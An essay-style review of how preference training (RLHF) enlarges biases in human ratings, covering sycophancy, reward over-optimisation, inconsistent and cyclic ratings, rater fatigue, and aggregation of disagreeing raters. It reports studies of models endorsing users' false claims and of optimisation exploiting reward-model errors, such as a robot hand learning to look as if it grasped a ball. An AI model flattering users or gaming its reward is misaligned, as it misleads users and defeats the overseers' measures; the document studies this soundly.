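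The 30 to 40% figure has some weaknesses. The instruction to support the user may also have made answers warmer or more assertive, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment, so part of the gap may reflect style. A few prompts also contain nothing to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

To test the prediction about direction, the researchers sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to ordinary answers from a different language model. As N grew, the selected answers endorsed the user's mistake more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap, as predicted. The same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers, so this experiment tests what a gap does, not whether it comes from human ratings. The language model was also more sycophantic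 after reinforcement learning than before it, but this comparison involved only one pair of models.

### Does real training follow the rule?

In their theorems about training, Shapira and colleagues assume that the developer has unlimited comparisons, that the reward model can represent any pattern of rewards, and that training reaches the exact optimum. They acknowledge that limited data, limited models and errors in the reward could change the predicted effect.

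Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the covariance rule in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They took a language model with 1.7 billion parameters partway through reinforcement learning and edited its reward model to favour headings, bold type, lists and closing summaries more or less. They then sampled the model's current answers, calculated the covariance between each feature and the change in reward, and fixed their forecasts before any run began. After 200 further steps of training, the forecasts explained 82% of the changes in length and formatting. They also correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the covariance gave a consistent result.

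Wang and colleagues excluded two of their eight edited reward models from this analysis, under a rule set in advance, because many answers hit the length limit. They did not study sycophancy. Still, their runs show that the covariance rule can predict what reinforcement learning does to a real model, despite its idealisations.

They also found that the model's response to an edit levelled off during training at about half the theoretical optimum predicted by the formula. The percentages in the worked example therefore overstate what training at a given β would achieve.

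On the other hand, developers may use far higher values of β than those in the example. Values of β can't be compared without knowing the scale of the rewards because, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as changing the drift penalty. Wang and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.005, which is β = 200 in the notation used here. Because they rescaled the rewards, this corresponds to about 93 in the worked example. At that value, the exact optimum would turn a 51 to 49 preference for endorsement into an endorsement rate of 95%, and half that value would still give 73%.

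These figures could help explain why assistants in Cheng and colleagues' results on advice validated users' feelings far more often than the slight preference for validation in the ratings would suggest. Suppose that a starting model validated users in 22% of cases, as people do, that a validating answer won 55% of comparisons, and that reward depended on nothing else. A β of about 11 would then raise the rate to the assistants' 72%. The slight preference in the ratings could therefore explain the difference, although nobody has traced these assistants' training to see whether it did.

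In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic without any raters, rewarding it only for correct answers. Each prompt also contained a hint from a user, and the researchers varied how often the hints were right. When at least half were right, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. Each question had four options, so an answer that matched the hint was more likely to be correct than one picked at random, and agreement therefore had a positive covariance with reward.

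To track the rise in agreement, Soubki and colleagues applied the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. The equation closely matched the measured change. This is weaker evidence than the forecasts of Wang and colleagues, because the equation is true by definition for a trait like this and the researchers calculated it from the model's probabilities after each update. The change in behaviour matters more than the match, because it shows that optimisation can enlarge sycophancy whenever agreement happens to accompany success.

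### Over-optimisation and Goodhart's law

So far the reward has reflected what raters prefer, but a separate problem arises when the reward model wrongly predicts their preferences and training exploits the error. In over-optimisation, the reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure levels off or falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

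In the classic experiment, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human raters because they could not afford enough human ratings to measure the effect precisely. They treated the large model's scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models on those labels and optimised language models against the smaller reward models. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept rising.

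Gao and colleagues found formulas that describe this curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. With a and b as constants that depend on the reward model, the true score is approximately

d(a − b·d) for best-of-N, and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

Under best-of-N, the true score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The formula behind these values was chosen using N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance.

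Random error in the reward model can explain part of the pattern. If the reward is the true score plus noise, optimisation selects some answers because noise raised their scores, so true quality improves less than the reward does. But under the usual assumptions about noise, true quality would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the training comparisons. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then give high scores to answers far longer than anyone would want.

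*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the over-optimisation formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's verdicts. Correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. They proved that, in a simplified model of the problem, the achievable gain in true quality grows as

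√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation brings no benefit and may do harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it doubles the safe divergence but raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, Aouad and colleagues found that the peak gain followed this pattern closely, even when they added noise that changed a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted about as well for their smallest reward model, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that the gain grows slowly. They too used a large reward model in place of people, one with 70 billion parameters.

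The covariance rule reliably predicts over-optimisation only over short stretches of training. Wang and colleagues used it to forecast which edits to their reward model would most widen the gap between its scores and those of two stronger reward models. Over the first 30 steps, the forecast ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual one. By step 200, the ranking had reversed for the edits they had designed as tests, though it held for realistic upgrades to the reward model. As training changes a model's answers, it also changes which features of those answers go with high reward.

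### How a slight skew towards length grows

A small bias in the ratings and an error in the reward model can together produce a much larger bias in the trained model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using reward models fitted to human comparisons. The summaries that raters preferred were only slightly longer than those they rejected, but after reinforcement learning the average summary was about twice as long as before. Raters also slightly preferred summaries that reused text from the original post, and the longest sequence shared with the post doubled in length after training.

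The covariance rule explains the direction of both changes. It does not show that raters would have approved of the final summaries, which were much longer than those they had compared. The reward models had to extrapolate, and raters who prefer a summary with a few extra words might not prefer one twice as long.

Another result points more clearly to the reward models. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50%. In the preference data, lists appeared in about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers, so raters had shown no overall preference for lists that training could enlarge. Either the reward models had learned a preference for lists that the data didn't support, or lists tended to appear alongside something else that raters did like.

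Eisenstein and colleagues tried to remove such errors by averaging the scores of five reward models. This helped when the models made different mistakes, which averaging cancels. On the summarisation task, a single reward model of the largest size chose a summary better than the starting model's 85% of the time on average, and a combination of five that had been pretrained separately did so 90% of the time. But the combined reward still led to longer summaries, more copying and more lists, because all five reward models favoured them. Averaging cannot cancel a preference that all the models share, whether they learned it from the raters or extrapolated in the same wrong way.

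### Why a perfect model of the raters would still enlarge their bias

Suppose a developer eliminates over-optimisation by building a reward model that predicts every rater's choices exactly. If the starting model endorses a false claim half of the time and raters prefer endorsement by 60 to 40, the trained model endorses the claim 60% of the time at β = 1, which matches the raters' split. With the same reward model, it endorses the claim 88% of the time at β = 5 and 98% of the time at β = 10.

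The result follows from the objective, which is to raise the average reward and not to reproduce the proportions in which raters chose. If endorsing answers have the higher reward, every shift towards them raises the average, and only the drift penalty holds the model back. (When raters split 60 to 40 because their tastes differ, the same arithmetic drives out the answers that the minority prefers.)

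Remedies for over-optimisation do not remove bias in the ratings themselves. More comparisons, larger reward models and fresh ratings during training all bring the reward closer to what raters choose, including what they choose for bad reasons. These remedies could even make the bias worse, because a more accurate reward model directs more of the optimisation towards the raters' preferences and less towards noise.

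In 2022, Gao and colleagues recognised that their experiment could not capture what happens when raters choose answers that merely appear to be what they want, because their substitute for human raters was right by definition. As an example, they cite a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

Lower optimisation pressure limits the growth of the bias, but it also limits the benefits of training. In the worked example, reducing β from 5 to 1 lowers endorsement of the false answer from 76.5% to 39.1% on prompts where raters prefer that answer. On prompts where they prefer the truth, the same change raises it from 5.3% to 22.2%. Shapira and colleagues propose a more selective correction, a reward penalty for answers that endorse false claims. This would require a reliable way to detect those answers during training.

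## The view that many ratings do not express a preference

The mathematics of amplification assumes that raters prefer one kind of answer to another. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether they always do. They point out that RLHF assumes that each rater has a preference, that the task records it accurately, and that combining many ratings recovers what people want. Research on disagreement among raters mostly concerns the last assumption, but the paper argues that the other two come first, because no method of combining ratings can recover preferences that the raters never had.

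They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. They doubt this for unfamiliar or value-laden judgments, such as whether an answer is harmful, politically neutral or suitably supportive. They sort ratings into four types. A non-attitude is a rating from someone who has no opinion but has to answer. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot, and it may be different next time. A measurement artifact results from a problem with the task, such as a rater misreading the scale. The fourth type is a genuine preference, and RLHF treats all ratings as if they were of this type.

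### Opinions that people form when asked

The political scientist Philip Converse gave the classic account of non-attitudes in 1964. He analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, people's earlier answers poorly predicted their later ones. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion and were answering more or less at random. The rating scale in Anthropic's early interface had no midpoint, so raters without a preference still had to record one.

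In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people's preferences can depend on how they are asked. They offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern known as preference reversal.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that wording alone can change a choice. They described a disease expected to kill 600 people and asked which of two programmes to adopt. When people were told that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble. When a second group was told that 400 people would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome, 22% chose it. Slovic argued in 1995 that people in such cases often have no ready-made preference to report, and instead construct one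 from whatever considerations the question brings to mind.

People may show something like a preference reversal when they judge AI answers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual answers and, separately, comparisons between the same answers. The two methods gave different results for 58% of the comparisons made by people. Annotators seemed to reward detail when they scored answers one at a time and accuracy when they compared them. But the 58% includes cases where only one method produced a tie, and the scores and comparisons may have come from different people. Since one annotator matched the majority of three others on only about 63% of comparisons, disagreement between people could explain much of the result.

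### What happens when the same person rates twice

Ghafouri and colleagues used two existing datasets to check whether individuals rate similar prompts consistently. PRISM contains people's scores for answers from language models, and PluriHarms contains scores from 0 to 100 for how harmful a request is. They used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). One person in PRISM saw the same ordinary greeting and offer of help three times in reply to "Hello", and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

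Most of the 136 pairs are weaker evidence than that. Nearly all had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers, and a rater who scores different answers differently is doing what the task requires. A wider search in PRISM found a rate of 55% among almost 44,000 pairs, but it also relied on the similarity of prompts.

In 44 of the 136 pairs, the prompt, the answer and the model were the same. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. They studied only inconsistent pairs, so the 44 cases don't show how often people change their score for an exact repeat. The classification also depends on what the researchers thought people could care about. They classed inconsistent scores for greetings and thanks as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain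 the scores. They acknowledge, however, that a very unstable preference could also produce them.

In PluriHarms, they examined three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent despite different wording. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and not every decision is obviously right. For example, one pair matches a question about the degrees of Goldman Sachs executives with a question about where its chief executive went to college. The similarity threshold was also lower, at 0.7 instead of the 0.9 used for PRISM.

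Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random prompts, without using repeated ratings. By this measure, someone who gives every request about self-harm a score of 100 is perfectly consistent, while someone who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones is less consistent. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient, but the difference may partly reflect how they measured inconsistency.

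The size of the effect is also uncertain. In simulated panels of five raters, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is about 11%, and only the two counts added together come close to 18.6%. The researchers did not train a model on the filtered ratings and describe the effect on reward models as an open question.

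*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small but cleaner test in which ten people compared AI answers to their own queries, then compared the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They did so in 74% of comparisons where they had first called one answer much better, and in 59% where they had called it slightly better. The researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences, so near-identical answers don't explain the changes of mind.

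A repeat rate of 68% could be explained in two different ways. Raters may lean towards one answer in every comparison and choose it 80% of the time, so two choices match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or they may have firm preferences in 36% of comparisons and guess in the rest, which also gives 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68. In the first case every rating carries some information, while in the second, as Converse would have predicted, most carry none. Asking each person only twice cannot show which explanation is right.

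*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly raters hold to their choices. Fifty people chose the better of two AI answers, then explained their choice on a page that showed the chosen answer again. In a fifth of the trials, the page showed the rejected answer instead. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One person chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate. The experiment shows that people easily lose track of which unfamiliar text they picked, but not that they picked at random, because they chose with both answers in view. Some of their explanations also described the answer they had actually chosen.

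### Preferences that go in circles

A rater can give the same answers every time and still have preferences that a reward model can't represent. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model that agreed with all three choices would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. If the rater makes each of these choices 60% of the time, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives A, B and C the same reward, so it predicts an even split for every pair and captures none of the rater's preferences.

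Cycles can arise when a rater weighs several qualities. The rater might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its warmth. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, doesn't regard this as true inconsistency, because the rater has changed the criterion between comparisons. That is easy to do when the instructions ask only which answer is better overall. (A group can also produce a cycle when every member's own ranking is consistent.)

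Studies of other subjects have found few cycles. In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 250 people compared statements about their motives, and 5% of the sets of three formed no consistent order. About 62% of the participants had no such sets. *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings* reports 8% for a similar task, and 2.6% when people put ages, heights and weights in order, where a violation can only be a mistake. Schmidt and Stolpe (2011), in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, found no substantial or systematic cycles in choices between states of health. By comparison, Amidei calculates that random guessing among three items would produce cycles 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles. If ties are allowed, guessing would break consistency 52% of the time.

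None of these studies used AI answers, which differ in more ways than people's heights do. Researchers developing methods for cyclic preferences have tested those methods on artificial cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) created cycles from existing scores for honesty, helpfulness and other qualities by switching from one quality to another between comparisons.

A person's recorded choices can also form a circle because their preferences change, even if those preferences are never circular at any one time. Someone who ranks the answers A, B, C on Monday and C, A, B on Tuesday might choose A over B and B over C on the first day, then C over A on the second. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, criticised an earlier study for identifying people with circular preferences without a proper model of such variation. *Contextuality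 in Collective Intelligence* describes experiments by David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna, who concluded that the cycles they observed were real preferences and not noise.

Developers can handle cycles in two ways. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proposes the General Preference Model, which can represent a cycle because it describes each answer with several numbers instead of one. But within a cycle every answer loses to another, so there is no best answer to train towards. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) instead corrects or gives less weight to comparisons that form a cycle and contradict a trusted reward model. This makes the data easier to fit, but it may remove cycles that reflect raters' real preferences.

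### Fatigue and strain

Instability would be more serious if it affected many raters at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that working conditions could cause this. Raters who spend weeks on distressing material, with high quotas and little support, might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If a whole team shifted together, its members would still agree with one another, so a laboratory would not detect the change by measuring agreement or by testing its reward model on more ratings from the same team.

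Suppose strain affects a fraction f of ratings and, in each of those, raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ. The overall probability then rises by f · δ. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, f is 0.2 and δ is 0.15, so an even split becomes 53 to 47 and the comforting answer gains a reward advantage of about 0.12. At β = 5, an exactly optimised model would use a comforting style 44% of the time, up from 30% in the starting model.

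This shift would occur even if the raters' judgments were statistically independent. Shared conditions would also make the ratings less informative than the same number of independent ratings. By the same authors' calculation, 1,000 raters in teams of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each team, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

Nobody has tested the proposal on preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose their numbers for illustration, and most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing answers. Their planned pilot study of three versions of one open model would test only whether their measures of emotional style are reliable. Determining whether strain causes that style would require records of individual raters' work or a controlled experiment.

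Research on other labelling tasks confirms that some people's work changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows crowd workers through sessions of 200 images. One worker was almost perfect for about 120 images and then became much less accurate, though the researchers picked this worker as an extreme example. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labelled texts in successive batches. They increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, possibly because they were paying less attention. The trend was clear for two of them. Agreement fell most steeply in the batches where long runs of the same label became more common, so an ordinary agreement check would have caught this kind of fatigue.

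However, fatigue doesn't always make choices less coherent. *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions* reports that circular choices were no more likely late in a task than early.

### When errors average out

The standard reply to these concerns is that random errors cancel in large datasets. This is correct if raters err independently and are equally likely to err in either direction. Let p be the share of raters who prefer an answer and e the probability that a rater records the wrong choice. The recorded share is then

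0.5 + (p − 0.5)(1 − 2e)

As long as the error rate e is below 0.5, the recorded majority shrinks but still favours the same answer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer correcting a user's false claim to endorsing it, and each records the wrong choice 20% of the time. Then 56% of recorded choices favour correction, and with enough ratings a developer can measure that share precisely.

Now suppose the errors mostly favour endorsement. Raters who prefer the correction choose the endorsement by mistake 30% of the time, perhaps because they are tired and the endorsement is easier to read. Those who prefer the endorsement make the opposite mistake only 5% of the time. The overall error rate is still 20%, but now 56% of recorded choices favour endorsement, and collecting more ratings would not correct this. The table shows the effect on a model that initially endorses the claim 30% of the time.

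| Errors in the ratings | Recorded choices for correction | Endorsement after training at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 5% |
| 20%, equally likely in both directions | 56% | 11% |
| 20%, mostly towards endorsement | 44% | 59% |

Real ratings show both patterns. In PluriHarms, 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart to two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software. These differences cancelled out, leaving average scores of 48 and 49. For the two reactor prompts, 24% of people gave scores that far apart, but the averages were 80 and 65. More raters would make the average for the software question more reliable, but would not remove the effect of wording on the reactor prompts.

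The same contrast appears in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers. Two annotators each labelled 80 items twice without knowing it, and gave the same label both times to 61 and 67 items respectively. The first annotator changed a label to "annoying" three times and from "annoying" four times, so those changes nearly cancelled out. The second labelled 5.6% of recent items "annoying" in one batch and 10.0% in another, which was labelled on a different day.

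Showing items in random order can stop some rating errors from all going in the same direction. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed giving lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective texts. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so this effect would not have shifted everyone's score for a given text in the same direction. Other suspected errors may not occur at all. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports no tendency among people comparing AI answers to favour the first or the second.

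Wu compared random and targeted errors by training reward models on HH-RLHF with some of its labels reversed. With up to 30% reversed at random, the smaller of two models still predicted more than 61% of choices correctly. The average reward difference between chosen and rejected answers was more sensitive to errors, and halved when Wu reversed about 16% of labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward differences nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. Raters are also least certain about close pairs. But Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, whereas raters who guessed would get about half of them right, so the experiment probably overstates the damage that hesitant raters do.

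Defenders of current methods also point to richer statistical models, which estimate each rater's reliability or each item's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that these models can describe many kinds of inconsistency, but they object to treating both ratings with no opinion behind them and ratings that depend on wording as noise. They argue that the first kind should be discarded, while the second may still be informative if the wording stays fixed.

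A more basic limit of these models is that they cannot detect, from choices alone, errors that lean the same way for everyone. They can identify a rater who guesses only because that rater disagrees with other people or with their own earlier choices. If endorsement gets a 56% share, the data look the same whether 56% of raters prefer it or only 40% do and mistakes supply the rest. Separating the two requires ratings under different conditions or some independent knowledge of the truth, such as Hosking and colleagues' own error counts.

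## The view that one reward cannot stand for people who disagree

Two raters can disagree even when each is consistent and sincere. One may want a short reply and the other a thorough one. Standard preference training merges their choices into a single reward. On this view, the merging is the problem, and the raters may have done nothing wrong.

### How often raters differ, and over what

Public datasets often give only one merged label for each comparison, which hides disagreement. For *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual ratings behind two such datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between an annotator's two scores as a preference.

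A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did. Agreement between annotators was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Annotators strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

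The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and labelled the likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |
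| One answer refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, so an average preference for long answers can hide many people who want short ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects personal preference rather than mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators, and agreed only moderately with one another about which causes applied.

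Disagreement can be milder when answers are easier to check. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), Yan, Lou and colleagues compared trained in-house annotators with people hired from the general public. Both groups judged 209 pairs of answers on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics, and could call a pair equal. They agreed on 70% of pairs and preferred opposite answers on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group preferred an answer and the other called the pair equal.

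Some disagreement may come from the wording of the task. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could pass every consistency test. Clearer instructions would resolve this kind of disagreement, but not disagreement between people who agree on what the word means and still want different answers.

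### When the majority wins and the average user loses

Suppose 70% of raters slightly prefer answer A, which is worth 1 to them, and the other 30% strongly prefer answer B, which is worth 5 to them. Each group gets 0 from the other answer. If everyone chooses the answer they prefer, A wins 70 to 30, even though its average benefit is only 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and B's is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5.

A reward model fitted to these choices scores A about 0.85 higher than the other answer. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, the optimal model gives A more often as optimisation pressure β increases.

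| What the model does | Benefit to those who prefer A | Benefit to those who prefer B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, A half of the time | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.10 |
| Training at β = 1, A 70% of the time | 0.70 | 1.50 | 0.94 |
| Training at β = 5, A 98.6% of the time | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Always B | 0 | 5 | 1.50 |
| Each user's preferred answer | 1 | 5 | 2.20 |

Training on sincere and consistent choices therefore makes the average user worse off than before. The example depends on two disputable assumptions: that one person's 5 can be compared with another's 1, and that the aim is to maximise the average. A rule that favours whoever feels most strongly also has its own dangers.

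If raters sometimes chose the answer they like less, their choices would reveal something about how strongly they feel. Suppose each rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, using that rater's own values. The people who slightly prefer A then choose A 73% of the time, and those who strongly prefer B choose B more than 99% of the time. A's overall share of choices falls from 70% to 51%. If choices were noisier still, as though everyone's values were half as large, A's share would be 46% and B would win.

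### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. They imagine an assistant that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the assistant mention the grants less often, which slightly benefits the majority but badly harms the students who need the money.

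They prove that, in such cases, a standard reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the basis of a well-known voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of beating the alternatives. The proof assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons, that every pair of answers comes up equally often, and that the reward model can fit any pattern.

The Borda count favours the majority's choice when there are only two answers, but it may not when there are three. Suppose 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A is preferred to each of the others by 60% of raters, so its average win rate is 0.6. B is preferred to A by 40% and to C by 100%, so its average is 0.7. The reward model therefore puts B first, even though most raters prefer A. Without C, A would have come first.

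The rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% who prefer A pretended to like C better than B, B's average would fall to 0.4 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who understood this could misreport their preferences to influence the model.

A reward model trained on merged preferences still ranks answers by average benefit if hidden context only adds random variation that is independent for each answer and has the same distribution for all of them, and if a mild technical condition holds. The worked example breaks the same-distribution requirement because people's values for B vary much more than their values for A.

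Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if raters always choose what they prefer, no method can guarantee a correct ranking by average benefit, even with unlimited comparisons, because different benefits can lead to the same choices. In the worked example, if B were worth 2 instead of 5 to the people who prefer it, its average benefit would be 0.6 and A would be the better answer, but every rater would still make the same choices.

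### Distortion: how much benefit comparisons can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible loss with a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any model could achieve to the average benefit the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users may get half the average benefit that was possible.

Their analysis gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 for each user, and allows users to differ in any way. Each user chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with their own values multiplied by a number c, which measures how reliably choices follow preferences. If each user makes one comparison and nothing limits drift from the starting model, no method can guarantee a distortion below

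(c/2) · (1 + e^−c) / (1 − e^−c)

This limit is about 1.5 at c = 2.5, 2.5 at c = 5 and 5 at c = 10. More reliable choices make the limit worse because they reveal less about how strongly people feel. The noisy version of the worked example has c = 5, and a model that always gave A would have a distortion of 1.5/0.7, or about 2.1.

When c is large, RLHF without a limit on drift has a distortion of at least about c, which is twice the minimum. With a limit on drift, its distortion can grow exponentially with c, or even be unbounded if the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

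These results assume a very large number of users and a model that can give any mix of answers to a prompt. They also describe the worst case, which could be rare. They show that good average results are not guaranteed, but not how much benefit existing assistants lose.

### Preference collapse

Even with a perfect reward model, training can stop a model from giving the answers that a minority prefers. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse", in which the model virtually ignores the minority. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and nothing limits how far the model can drift from its starting point, the optimal model gives that answer every time.

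The usual drift penalty prevents this but introduces another bias, towards whatever the starting model already favoured. At β = 1, the output matches the raters' split only if the starting model gives both answers equally often. If it gives A 10% of the time and raters prefer A by 60 to 40, the optimum at β = 1 gives A, the majority's choice, only 14% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues assume that training reaches the exact optimum. They compared pairs of answers from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and found that the starting model often gave one answer a far higher probability than the other, perhaps because the answers differed in length. But these are probabilities of exact texts, and a model can word the same opinion in many ways, so the result doesn't show how often it would express each opinion.

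Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, calculate the effect at typical settings, where β is between 10 and 100 in the notation used here. If the starting model is evenly balanced, an 80 to 20 preference becomes 99.9999% at β = 10. Real training may stop well short of that optimum, as Wang and colleagues found, but even half that β would give 99.9%.

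Both groups propose changing the penalty to reward variety. Xiao and colleagues' version reduced the mismatch between Llama 2's output and the reward model's preferences by about 29%, but the average answer became more than twice as long. Slocum and colleagues prove that their method can make the output proportional to the raters' preferences, although it worked best somewhere between proportionality and standard training. They suggest that favouring the majority helps remove random errors.

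Proportional output is a doubtful goal for questions of fact. If 20% of raters preferred the false claim about the Great Wall, a proportional model would repeat it in one answer out of five. Proportional output also serves minorities poorly, because each user gets a random answer instead of the one that suits them. In the worked example, a proportional model gives those who prefer B the answer they want only 30% of the time.

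### Who loses

When one group supplies most of the data, its preferences dominate even if the reward model has information about each user. *PAFO* (2026) describes this problem in personalised reward models trained on mixed data. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites evidence that models can predict the majority's choices well and still mispredict those of minority annotators.

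In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) measured how dialect affects 17 reward models, using 1,843 comparisons in mainstream American English and rule-based translations of them into African American English. The models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average in the translated versions, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a PIN if the question was in mainstream English, but did the opposite if it was in African American English.

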